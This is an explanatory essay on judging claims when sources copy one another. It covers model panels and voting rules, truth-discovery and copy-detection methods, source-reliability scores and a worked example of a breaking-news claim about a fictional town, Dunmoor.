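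Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, consider models whose answers depend on the truth only through something they all share, which at Dunmoor would be the hundred web pages. They prove that no calculation based on the models' votes alone can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one, however many models vote. Polling more models only gives a more precise estimate of what those pages lead models to say.

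### When a mixed panel helps

Panels do better when their members make different mistakes. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of picking one. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the most common answer among the 12 was right for 36.7 per cent of problems. This rose to 56.7 per cent when four models from different companies solved each problem separately and Liu picked the solution that matched their most common answer. No way of picking could have done better, because the other problems had no correct solution among the 12.

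Some of this gain might come from adding stronger models, but Liu also found an advantage for mixed panels when the models had similar accuracy. The gain on graduate-level science questions was much smaller, from 33.3 to 35.9 per cent, and could have been due to chance.

Liu measured how often all the models agreed on the same wrong answer. This never happened on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 competitions, but it happened on 3 per cent of the science questions, 4 per cent of a larger set of olympiad mathematics problems and 14.3 per cent of a broad test of knowledge. A wrong calculation can end in almost any number, so independent mistakes rarely match. Multiple-choice options force some mistakes to match, and a well-known misconception leads several models to the same answer. A wrong guess at the date of the Dunmoor bridge could be almost any year, but the brochure makes 1931 far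 more likely than the others. A mixed panel would probably catch a model that invented 1937 but confirm one that had learned 1931.

### Searching for evidence against a unanimous answer

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) examines a medical question-answering system that samples eight answers from one model. On a standard set of exam questions, all eight answers agreed at once in 746 cases and were wrong in 100 of these (13.4 per cent). On a set of expert-level questions, 79 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong. A system can test such agreement by looking for reasons to reject the shared answer.

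The researchers had the system write search queries to find support for a different answer, retrieve medical texts and answer again, with an instruction to play devil's advocate. Depending on the test, unanimous answers changed 14 to 26.5 per cent of the time when they were wrong and 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of the time when they were right. A change is therefore evidence that the first answer was wrong.

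By itself, though, the search removes few errors. Suppose that it changes 20 per cent of the 100 wrong answers and 4 per cent of the 646 right ones. The system would then flag 20 wrong answers and 26 right ones, and 80 of the 700 it still trusted (11.4 per cent) would be wrong. The search also works only if contrary evidence exists and the system can find it. It might find the Dunmoor council minutes, but an hour-old false report may have no rebuttal yet.

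If the answers aren't unanimous, a system can compare the reasoning behind them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, located the steps where solutions diverged and had a model judge those steps. When the majority was wrong but at least one solution was right, this method recovered the right answer 65 per cent of the time on school mathematics and 82 per cent on competition problems. It suits mathematics, where a model can check a step by redoing it, but to check a date the model would need the records behind each answer.

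### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes another voting rule, which can select the correct answer even when most voters are wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because the city is famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate the rule with invented numbers:

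| Voters | Share of voters | Vote | Predicted share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 80% | Yes | 95% |
| Informed | 20% | No | 80% |

The average prediction is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80, or 92 per cent "yes" and 8 per cent "no". The actual shares are 80 and 20 per cent, so the rule picks "no" because it is more popular than predicted. The rule works here because the people who know about Harrisburg also know that most others don't, while the uninformed expect nearly everybody to agree with them.

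Weighting votes by confidence would not have corrected the majority in the original experiment, because the two sides were about equally confident. Over 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the new rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote, and on the state capitals alone it made 48 per cent fewer. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can still choose the wrong answer if the available evidence is misleading.

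The principle behind the rule applies to any count of opinions. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) argues that an answer should count for less if it would be popular whether or not it was true. If 80 per cent of people would have chosen an answer had it been true, a 60 per cent majority for it is evidence against it. Web pages seldom include predictions about other pages, but someone who writes "most guides give 1931, but the minutes show 1934" has some of the informed voter's knowledge. Such a correction can also be wrong, as the one about spinach was.

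The rule has not carried over well to language models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models what percentage of other models would say yes, and found no consistent gain from using the predictions. On the 35 exam questions, choosing the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80 per cent of the time. That is less remarkable than it sounds, because the models were wrong about most of those questions, so reversing almost any vote would have scored well. (An appendix says instead that the rule brought large gains on this exam, but the separate results for each model don't support that.)

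In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect little from the rule. They estimate the predictions from how models' answers usually coincide, and prove that a majority vote then favours the right answer, on average, at least as strongly as the rule does. They suggest that models have less of the shared bias that the rule corrects in people. However, their main proof assumes that models err independently and do no worse than chance, while the rule is meant for questions on which most voters make the same error. A more likely obstacle at Dunmoor is that a panel of models trained on the same pages may include no informed minority.

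Ai and colleagues had more success with weights based on each model's accuracy. For a choice between two answers, the best weight under their assumptions is the logarithm of the odds that the model is right. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time then outweighs five that are each right 60 per cent of the time. Measuring those accuracies directly requires questions with known answers.

### Testing confidence on claims of the same type

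A developer can correct a model's confidence by testing it on claims that resemble the ones users will ask about. For first-day news, the developer could save the model's verdicts on the day of each report and compare them with what investigators later established. If the model was right on 70 per cent of the claims it rated at 90 per cent confidence, the software should show users 70 per cent for such claims.

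The answer key for such a test must come from evidence. If the developer took it from the majority of web pages, the model would look well calibrated on the claims where it repeated a popular error.

The test also needs enough claims of each type. If 70 per cent of 200 claims are right, the true accuracy probably lies between 64 and 76 per cent. With 20 claims, the range is about 50 to 90 per cent, which is too wide to be much use. A developer has to compromise, because narrower types describe each claim better but contain fewer claims.

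Trusted examples can also show which voting method to use. Hossain and colleagues trained software to use 100 labelled examples from each new task to choose between a plain majority and three stricter or more specialised rules. It chose the plain majority for all eight sets of factual claims. This suggests that elaborate voting rules are seldom worth using, and that the labelled examples are more useful for measuring how often the majority is wrong.

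Developers should choose some of these examples at random, including some from the claims that a system rejects. Chang and Zhang describe a hypothetical conference where AI reviewers forward 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. The experts' decisions show that 60 per cent of the reviewers' choices were good, but not how many good papers the reviewers missed. Checking 192 randomly chosen papers from the other 800 would give an estimate of the share of all submissions that were good but missed, to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of AI reviewers.

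### Abstention and its cost

Once a model's confidence is reliable for a type of claim, its developer can use that confidence to decide when the model should abstain. Suppose a right verdict scores one point, a wrong one loses four and abstaining scores zero. If p is the probability that the verdict is right, the expected score for answering is p − 4(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is above 80 per cent.

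The model that assigns 90 per cent confidence to all 700 claims would answer every one and score 630 − 4 × 70, or 350 points. If its confidence were corrected by type, it would answer only the 500 old claims and score 490 − 4 × 10, or 450. The number of wrong verdicts would fall from 70 to 10, but users would lose 140 right ones. If the penalty for a wrong verdict were only two points, answering everything would be slightly better, at 490 points against 470.

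The medical system withheld more right answers for each error it avoided. Wang and colleagues combined the search for counter-evidence with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, then set a threshold using questions with known answers. The system answered about 55 per cent of the questions with unanimous votes, and 9.0 per cent of those answers were wrong. At these rates, it would answer about 413 of all 746 questions and get 37 of those wrong. It would withhold about 63 wrong answers and 270 right ones, or more than four right answers for every error avoided.

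The method's statistical guarantee is loose. It limits the error rate to 15 per cent, but the unanimous answers already had an error rate of 13.4 per cent before the system withheld any. A stricter limit would probably leave more questions unanswered.

Models don't reliably abstain from answering on their own. The AbstentionBench test (Kirichenko et al., 2025, cited in Wang et al.) found that leading models almost never abstained when they should have, and that training them to reason made this worse.

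Abstention also does the most harm where people most want an answer. If a model gives no judgement on first-day claims, its users are left with the rumour, and some will take the lack of an answer as a sign that the rumour is false. A model with a tested figure for such claims can tell users that about 70 per cent of them turn out to be true, and that all the reports of this one seem to come from the same source.

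## Tracing claims to independent and reliable sources

To tell a user that all the reports of a claim come from one source, a model has to work out which reports are copies. It also needs some idea of how reliable the source is. Database researchers studied both problems long before today's chatbots existed, because a program that merges data from many websites has to choose between conflicting values, a task they call truth discovery.

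### Estimating claims and sources together

A vote that weights websites by accuracy needs a score for each site, and usually nobody has produced one. To score a site, you need to know which of its statements are true, which is what the vote was supposed to find out. Truth discovery programs deal with this circularity by repeating the vote. They start by giving every site the same weight and picking the answer with the most support on each question. They then score each site by the share of its answers that match the picks, use the scores as weights in a new vote, and continue until the results stop changing.

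*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five sites list the employers of five computer scientists. Only Site 1 is right about all of them. Sites 4 and 5 copied from Site 3, and Site 5 added a mistake of its own.

| Scientist | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
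| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

*Data Fusion* (2015), a later account by the same researchers, starts with only the first three sites. In the first round of a simple version of the method, at least two of the three agree about everyone except Carey, for whom each site has a different answer. On the other four scientists, Site 1 matches the majority every time, Site 2 three times and Site 3 twice, so their scores are 100, 75 and 50 per cent. The second round uses these scores as weights, which breaks the tie in favour of UC Irvine, the correct answer. The new scores are 100, 60 and 40 per cent, which are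 the sites' true accuracies.

This no longer works when the two copiers are added. In the first round, the wrong employers of DeWitt, Carey and Halevy get three votes each, so Sites 3 and 4 score 100 per cent, Site 5 scores 80, Site 1 scores 40 and Site 2 scores 20. Wisconsin's lead for DeWitt grows from 3 votes to 2 in the first round to 2.8 to 0.6 in the second. Further rounds don't change the result, and Site 1, the only site without a mistake, stays at 40 per cent.

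Weighting sources by their estimated accuracy can give worse results than simply counting them. When Dong and colleagues simulated a set of sources in which four out of five were copiers, the programs that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than simple voting.

### Inferring copying from shared errors

Two students who make the same odd mistake in an exam have probably copied, whereas a shared right answer may only mean that both knew it. Dong and colleagues express this as a likelihood ratio. Suppose a site working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, each question has ten equally likely false answers, and a copier has an 80 per cent chance of taking each answer from the other site and otherwise works alone.

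If two sites are each right 80% of the time and answer independently, both give the true answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If one instead copies 80% of its answers from the other, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.768. A shared true answer therefore favours copying by only 1.2 to 1.

If two independent sites are each wrong with probability 0.2, and there are 10 equally likely false answers, they give the same false answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 10, or 0.004. If the second site instead copies the first 80% of the time, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004, or about 0.161. A shared false answer is therefore evidence of copying, because copying makes it about 40 times as likely. Different answers are evidence against copying, because they are five times as likely if the sites are independent.

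Sites 3 and 4 share three false answers and two true ones, which together favour copying by about 94,000 to 1. Sites 1 and 2 agree on three of the five scientists, but all three shared answers are true and the sites differ on the other two scientists, so the evidence is about 14 to 1 against copying.

The program reduces the weight of a suspected copier's vote instead of discarding it, because the site may have found some of its answers independently. In the published run, the three votes for Washington as Halevy's employer eventually count as 1.25, against 1.85 for Google's two. The full version, which also estimates accuracy, gets all five employers right and puts the sites' accuracies at 97, 61, 40, 40 and 21 per cent, very close to the true values. To get these results, it has to check for copying before the first vote. Otherwise Site 3's errors win that vote, and the program then mistakes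 them for true answers that the three sites happen to share.

The researchers also tried the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. For 100 of the books, they compared the results with the names on the cover. Voting gave the right list of authors for 71 books. Estimating the shops' accuracy alone raised this to 79, detecting copying alone to 83, and doing both to 87. A vote among the ten shops that others copied most was right for only 58 per cent of the books.

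### Where copy detection fails

The ratio of 40 to 1 applies only if somebody already knows that the shared answer is false. Under the same assumptions, agreement on an answer that may be true or false favours copying by 1.4 to 1. The program overcomes this by comparing sites on many questions, some of which have clear answers. Two accounts created this morning have no such history, so a model that compares their posts about an explosion has little evidence beyond wording and odd details.

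Yes-or-no claims are harder, because everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. With one possible false answer instead of ten, the ratio for a shared error falls from 40 to 4.2. An open question with one very tempting wrong answer poses a similar problem. For example, two people who think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania may have made the mistake independently.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that using shared errors to detect copying becomes ineffective when sites copy from a good source, because they then share few errors. The copied answer is usually right, but readers will be too confident in it because they will mistake one careful report for fifty independent ones.

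Organised liars can also avoid detection. Dong and colleagues simulated 25 ordinary sources and added a group of falsifiers, in which a leader invented a lie and followers repeated it. If the followers copied everything else from the leader, even 1,000 of them could not get a single lie accepted. If they copied only half of their other answers and chose the rest at random, six were enough. If the leader was otherwise always right and the followers copied 80 per cent of its other answers, four were enough for one lie, but more than 700 were needed for five. A network that publishes accurate football scores all year and one lie before an election is therefore much harder to detect than one that constantly repeats the same propaganda.

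Berti-Equille, one of the three researchers, has since tested these ideas on language models in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026). Berti-Equille points out that looking for shared errors becomes circular when the copiers are in the majority, because their answers then define what the program treats as true and they appear to share no errors. The paper therefore proposes grouping models by their origin, or by how often they agree on anything, true or false, and giving each group about one vote.

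In a panel of 13 question-answering systems built from five base models, the largest group, six systems based on Llama 3.2, was also the weakest. Giving each group about one vote raised the panel's accuracy on a broad exam from 62.4 to 71.6 per cent over 160 questions, and from 67.4 to 70.7 per cent over 10,000. But across 2,852 smaller panels, the same correction lowered accuracy when the largest group was the most accurate, and Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish the two situations without known answers. With 20 known answers, picking the single best system beat every voting method on three of the four tests.

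### Scoring websites by their facts

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied truth discovery to much of the web. They used software to extract 2.8 billion simple statements, such as a person's nationality, from more than two billion pages. Software often misreads a page, so their model estimated separately whether a page contained a statement and whether the statement was true. That way, the software's mistakes did not count against a site. The team could score about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

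The accuracy scores had little to do with popularity. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 ranked in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, Google's measure of how many important pages link to a site, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also checked 100 sites with very high accuracy scores by hand and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank. Most of the other 15 had too few facts worth knowing, as when a site about Hindi films mainly states that the films are in Hindi. None failed because its facts were wrong.

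*Knowledge-Based Trust* doesn't detect copying, which its researchers call an open problem for billions of sources. A hundred sites that copied the Dunmoor brochure could therefore raise one another's scores. One safeguard is starting from facts that somebody has already checked. When the team set the initial scores using Freebase, a public database of facts, the average squared error of the model's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Part of that improvement came from Freebase also supplying most of the answers used to measure the error.

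Language models make it possible to apply the same loop to ordinary prose. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) have a model answer a set of questions from each source separately, then alternate between estimating the correct answers and estimating each source's reliability. In one of their simulations, two poor sources date the return of a television series to November 2018 and one good source dates it to November 2017. A simple majority vote picks the wrong date, but a vote weighted by estimated reliability picks the correct one, 2017. The simulated sources made their errors independently, so this doesn't show that the method works when sources copy each other's errors.

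The researchers also tried it on three real sources, using Google News to check each claim.

| Source | Estimated share of true claims (%) | Actual share (%) | Claims judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5 | 16.5 | 94.9 |
| Politician B | 53.9 | 60.6 | 93.2 |
| A breaking-news account on X | 66.0 | 73.8 | 79.5 |

PolitiFact chose which of the politicians' claims to check, so the shares do not measure the politicians' general honesty. The search may also have found PolitiFact's own verdicts. The method was weakest on the breaking-news account, and the researchers attributed this to a lack of other reports to compare it with. Reliability scores are therefore hardest to obtain for the kind of source that matters most in the first hours after an event.

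A simpler approach is to show a model all the conflicting values and ask which are right. In *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) found that this beat four older methods on data about books, films and flights. The model may have done better partly because it could recognise that "J.R.R. Tolkien" and "John Ronald Reuel Tolkien" are the same author. It may also have learned in training who wrote a famous book, though probably not the departure gate of a flight in 2011. None of the four older methods checks whether sources copied each other, so the comparison does not show whether a model can replace a program that does.

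### Two sources, primary documents and later reports

Journalists usually have one claim to check rather than a table of thousands. A common newsroom standard, the two-source rule, requires a reporter to have two sources before publishing. Metales and colleagues note that these sources must be independent. Two newspapers that quote the same police spokesman count as one source, and so do two officials who heard the news from the same colleague in the same meeting.

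The protection this gives depends on the sources and the claim. Suppose a surprising claim has starting odds of 1 to 100. Two independent sources that are each right 95 per cent of the time raise its probability to 78 per cent, but two that are each right 65 per cent of the time raise it only to about 3 per cent. The rule works for an editor who also judges how good the sources are. Software that only counts apparently separate groups of articles doesn't do this, which is why colluding sources could deceive it in Metales and colleagues' experiment.

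Checking the primary document can make it unnecessary to count how many sources agree. The majority answer among the bookshops was wrong for 29 books in 100, which the researchers found by checking the covers. A document is most useful when it creates the fact in question, as a court order, a contract or a law does. It is weaker when it is one party's account of events. A police report proves what an officer wrote, and a company's statement about its own safety record still needs checking.

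A source's date matters as much as its origin. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. The report began when an old article about the airline's real 2002 bankruptcy resurfaced in 2008 and readers took it for news. The article had been accurate and came from a reputable newspaper, but the bankruptcy court's records would have shown that there was no new case.

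Searching for corrections and later reports takes little effort and catches errors that all these methods miss, such as a claim that a good source has since withdrawn. The query needs to name what would have replaced the claim. A search for "four dead Dunmoor bridge" will mostly find the reprints, while a search for the hospital's statement or the inquest may show that nobody died. How much an empty search supports the claim depends on whether anyone would have published a correction by then.

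### Lists of trusted outlets

A list of reliable outlets is quick to use and doesn't require a history of shared claims. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each type of source a reliability score and multiplies each document's search score by the reliability score for its source type. This can push an eyewitness's post so far down the results that it never reaches the model.

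*MIRAGE* (2026) uses trust more cautiously. Its score for a claim is ln(1 + n), where n is the number of independent supporters, plus half of a trust weight between 0.2 and 0.9, plus a small term for search rank. Leaving rank aside, one supporter from the most trusted kind of site gives a score of 1.14, and two from the least trusted kind give 1.20. The designers wanted agreement to outweigh reputation, which makes sense if the two supporters are independent. But if one copied the other and the software doesn't detect it, an unreliable page and its copy can outscore a highly trusted source.

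Tests have sometimes measured whether a model agrees with trusted sources rather than whether it is right. In 2023 Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues at Google proposed a measure called trusted source alignment, which is how far a model agrees with trusted publishers on disputed claims. They built a test from fact-checkers' articles and found that accuracy rose from near chance in the smallest version of the PaLM 2 model to about 80 per cent in the largest. Accuracy here means agreement with the fact-checkers, so a model that repeats a fact-checker's mistake gains a point.

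Critics object that such a list reflects its makers' errors and politics. Its makers decide whether a government's statistics office is more reliable than an opposition newspaper, and a mistake in the list affects every answer. Small and foreign outlets suffer most, because the makers may never have heard of them. Hwang and colleagues also argue that reputation need not match reliability. Google's researchers found accurate but little-known sites, which supports this argument.

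Defenders of source lists can reply that no alternative is neutral. A system without a list favours whoever publishes the most pages, and Schuster and colleagues found that models already prefer some kinds of source to others. Users can at least read and dispute a published list.

That reply justifies having a list, but it doesn't justify trusting any particular one. A defensible list would give each outlet's record by subject, count its corrections, and let people outside the company challenge the entries. It should also be a starting estimate that better evidence can overturn. For example, a good newspaper's report on Dunmoor's bridge deserves more initial trust than an anonymous post, unless the post includes a photograph of the council minutes.

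### Verifying scientific claims

Claims in scientific papers are relatively easy to trace because the papers name their authors and cite their sources. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases. A typical claim is that one protein activates another, or that an object is a planet. The system had to answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain", and the researchers compared its answers with labels derived from the experts' records.

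They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without search, and then with the abstracts of the top five papers from one search. They also built ProClaim, a Claude-based system that searches repeatedly. It records relevant facts outside the prompt, each with its source paper and a note of whether it supports the claim, and stops when a separate program rates the evidence sufficient. The table shows the percentage of claims on which each matched the experts, counting "uncertain" as a miss.

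| Claims | Claude, no search | Claude, five abstracts | Gemini, no search | Gemini, five abstracts | ProClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein signalling (101) | 63 | 66 | 59 | 64 | 80 |
| Signals between cells (305) | 53 | 48 | 57 | 51 | 78 |
| Gene regulation (125) | 21 | 60 | 23 | 62 | 72 |
| Nuclear states (85) | 5 | 13 | 31 | 18 | 52 |
| Planets (102) | 7 | 36 | 46 | 38 | 66 |

On the largest set, signals between cells, both models did worse with five abstracts than with no search. Gemini also did worse on nuclear states and planets. Those two sets should have favoured searching, because the researchers had removed claims that a model could answer correctly without searching.

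The models often answered "refute" when they found no support in the abstracts, mistaking missing evidence for contrary evidence. A true claim may appear only in the body of a paper, or in the sixth search result, so its absence from five abstracts hardly counts against it. Even with one abstract chosen by experts, Claude matched the experts on only 60.3 per cent of claims in the two protein and cell sets combined, compared with 52.2 per cent with five abstracts fetched by a search.

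ProClaim's record of facts seems to explain much of its success. On 200 of the claims, Claude agreed with the experts 77 per cent of the time when it read only those facts, 70 per cent when it read the full text of the source papers, where available, and 65 per cent when it read the abstracts. Across all the claims, ProClaim scored 73 per cent and the general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex scored 68 per cent, but both agents did better than ProClaim on protein signalling and gene regulation.

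The systems scored low on nuclear states partly because they often answered "uncertain", which may be the right response to a thin literature. The experts supported 77 of the 85 claims, so a program that always answered "support" would have scored 91 per cent.

The labels also measure expert consensus rather than truth. For gene regulation, a claim counted as supported if at least five papers agreed on the direction of the effect. Greenberg's study of muscle disease showed how several papers can rest on one laboratory's data. ProClaim links each fact to a paper, but a model would also need a record of which papers share an experiment before it could treat papers as separate evidence.

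### A breaking-news claim, step by step

Suppose a user asks whether a chemical leak has made Dunmoor's tap water unsafe, and a search returns 46 pages, 45 of which report that it has. The table lists the steps a careful system could take and the closest existing test of each. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on live news.

| Step | Status | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Group copies | Tested | News articles with inserted claims; reworded copies are harder to find than reprints |
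| Find origins | Partly tested | Bookshop listings, with many shared items to compare |
| Weigh each origin | Partly tested | Sources with long records; less accurate for a breaking-news account |
| Look for disconfirming records | Partly tested | Medical exam questions |
| Date the verdict | Only reasonable | None |
| Say what would change it | Only reasonable | None |

The system first groups the copies. Thirty-one pages reprint a news agency's story almost word for word. Seven more are worded differently but keep the agency's misspelling of Millbrook Lane, so they probably come from the same story. Another seven repeat a post by a local resident. The last page is a notice in which the water company confirms that an alarm went off at six o'clock and that engineers are still testing the water.

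The system next traces each account to its origin. The agency quotes an unnamed council official, and the resident heard about the leak from a friend who works for the council. These could be the same person, so the system counts them as one source. Neither the agency nor the resident mentions a test result.

The system needs a starting probability to weigh the agency's story. Suppose one alarm in five at the waterworks follows a real leak, so the odds of a leak are 1 to 4. Suppose also that the agency is six times as likely to run such a story when there is a leak as when there isn't. The story then raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent. The 44 other pages that report a leak don't change this probability.

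The system then looks for a record that should exist if the claim is true. The health authority publishes a warning when it learns that water is unsafe, but it has published none by nine o'clock. If half of all real leaks lead to a warning within three hours, the missing warning halves the odds of a leak, and the probability falls to 43 per cent.

A more helpful reply than abstaining would be: "As of 9 pm on Tuesday, no test has confirmed a leak. The reports seem to come from one council official, and the water company is still testing." The system should also recommend drinking bottled water until the results arrive, because a night without tap water is a minor inconvenience and a real leak could make people ill.

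The reply should also tell the user what to watch for. A laboratory result would probably settle the question, and confirmation from a second official who had seen the readings would make a leak more likely. Two hundred more reprints would not change the probability, but continued silence from officials would lower it. If 95 per cent of real leaks lead to a warning by midnight and none has come by then, the probability of a leak drops to about 7 per cent. A developer would have to estimate these rates from past alarms and agency stories before showing such percentages to users.
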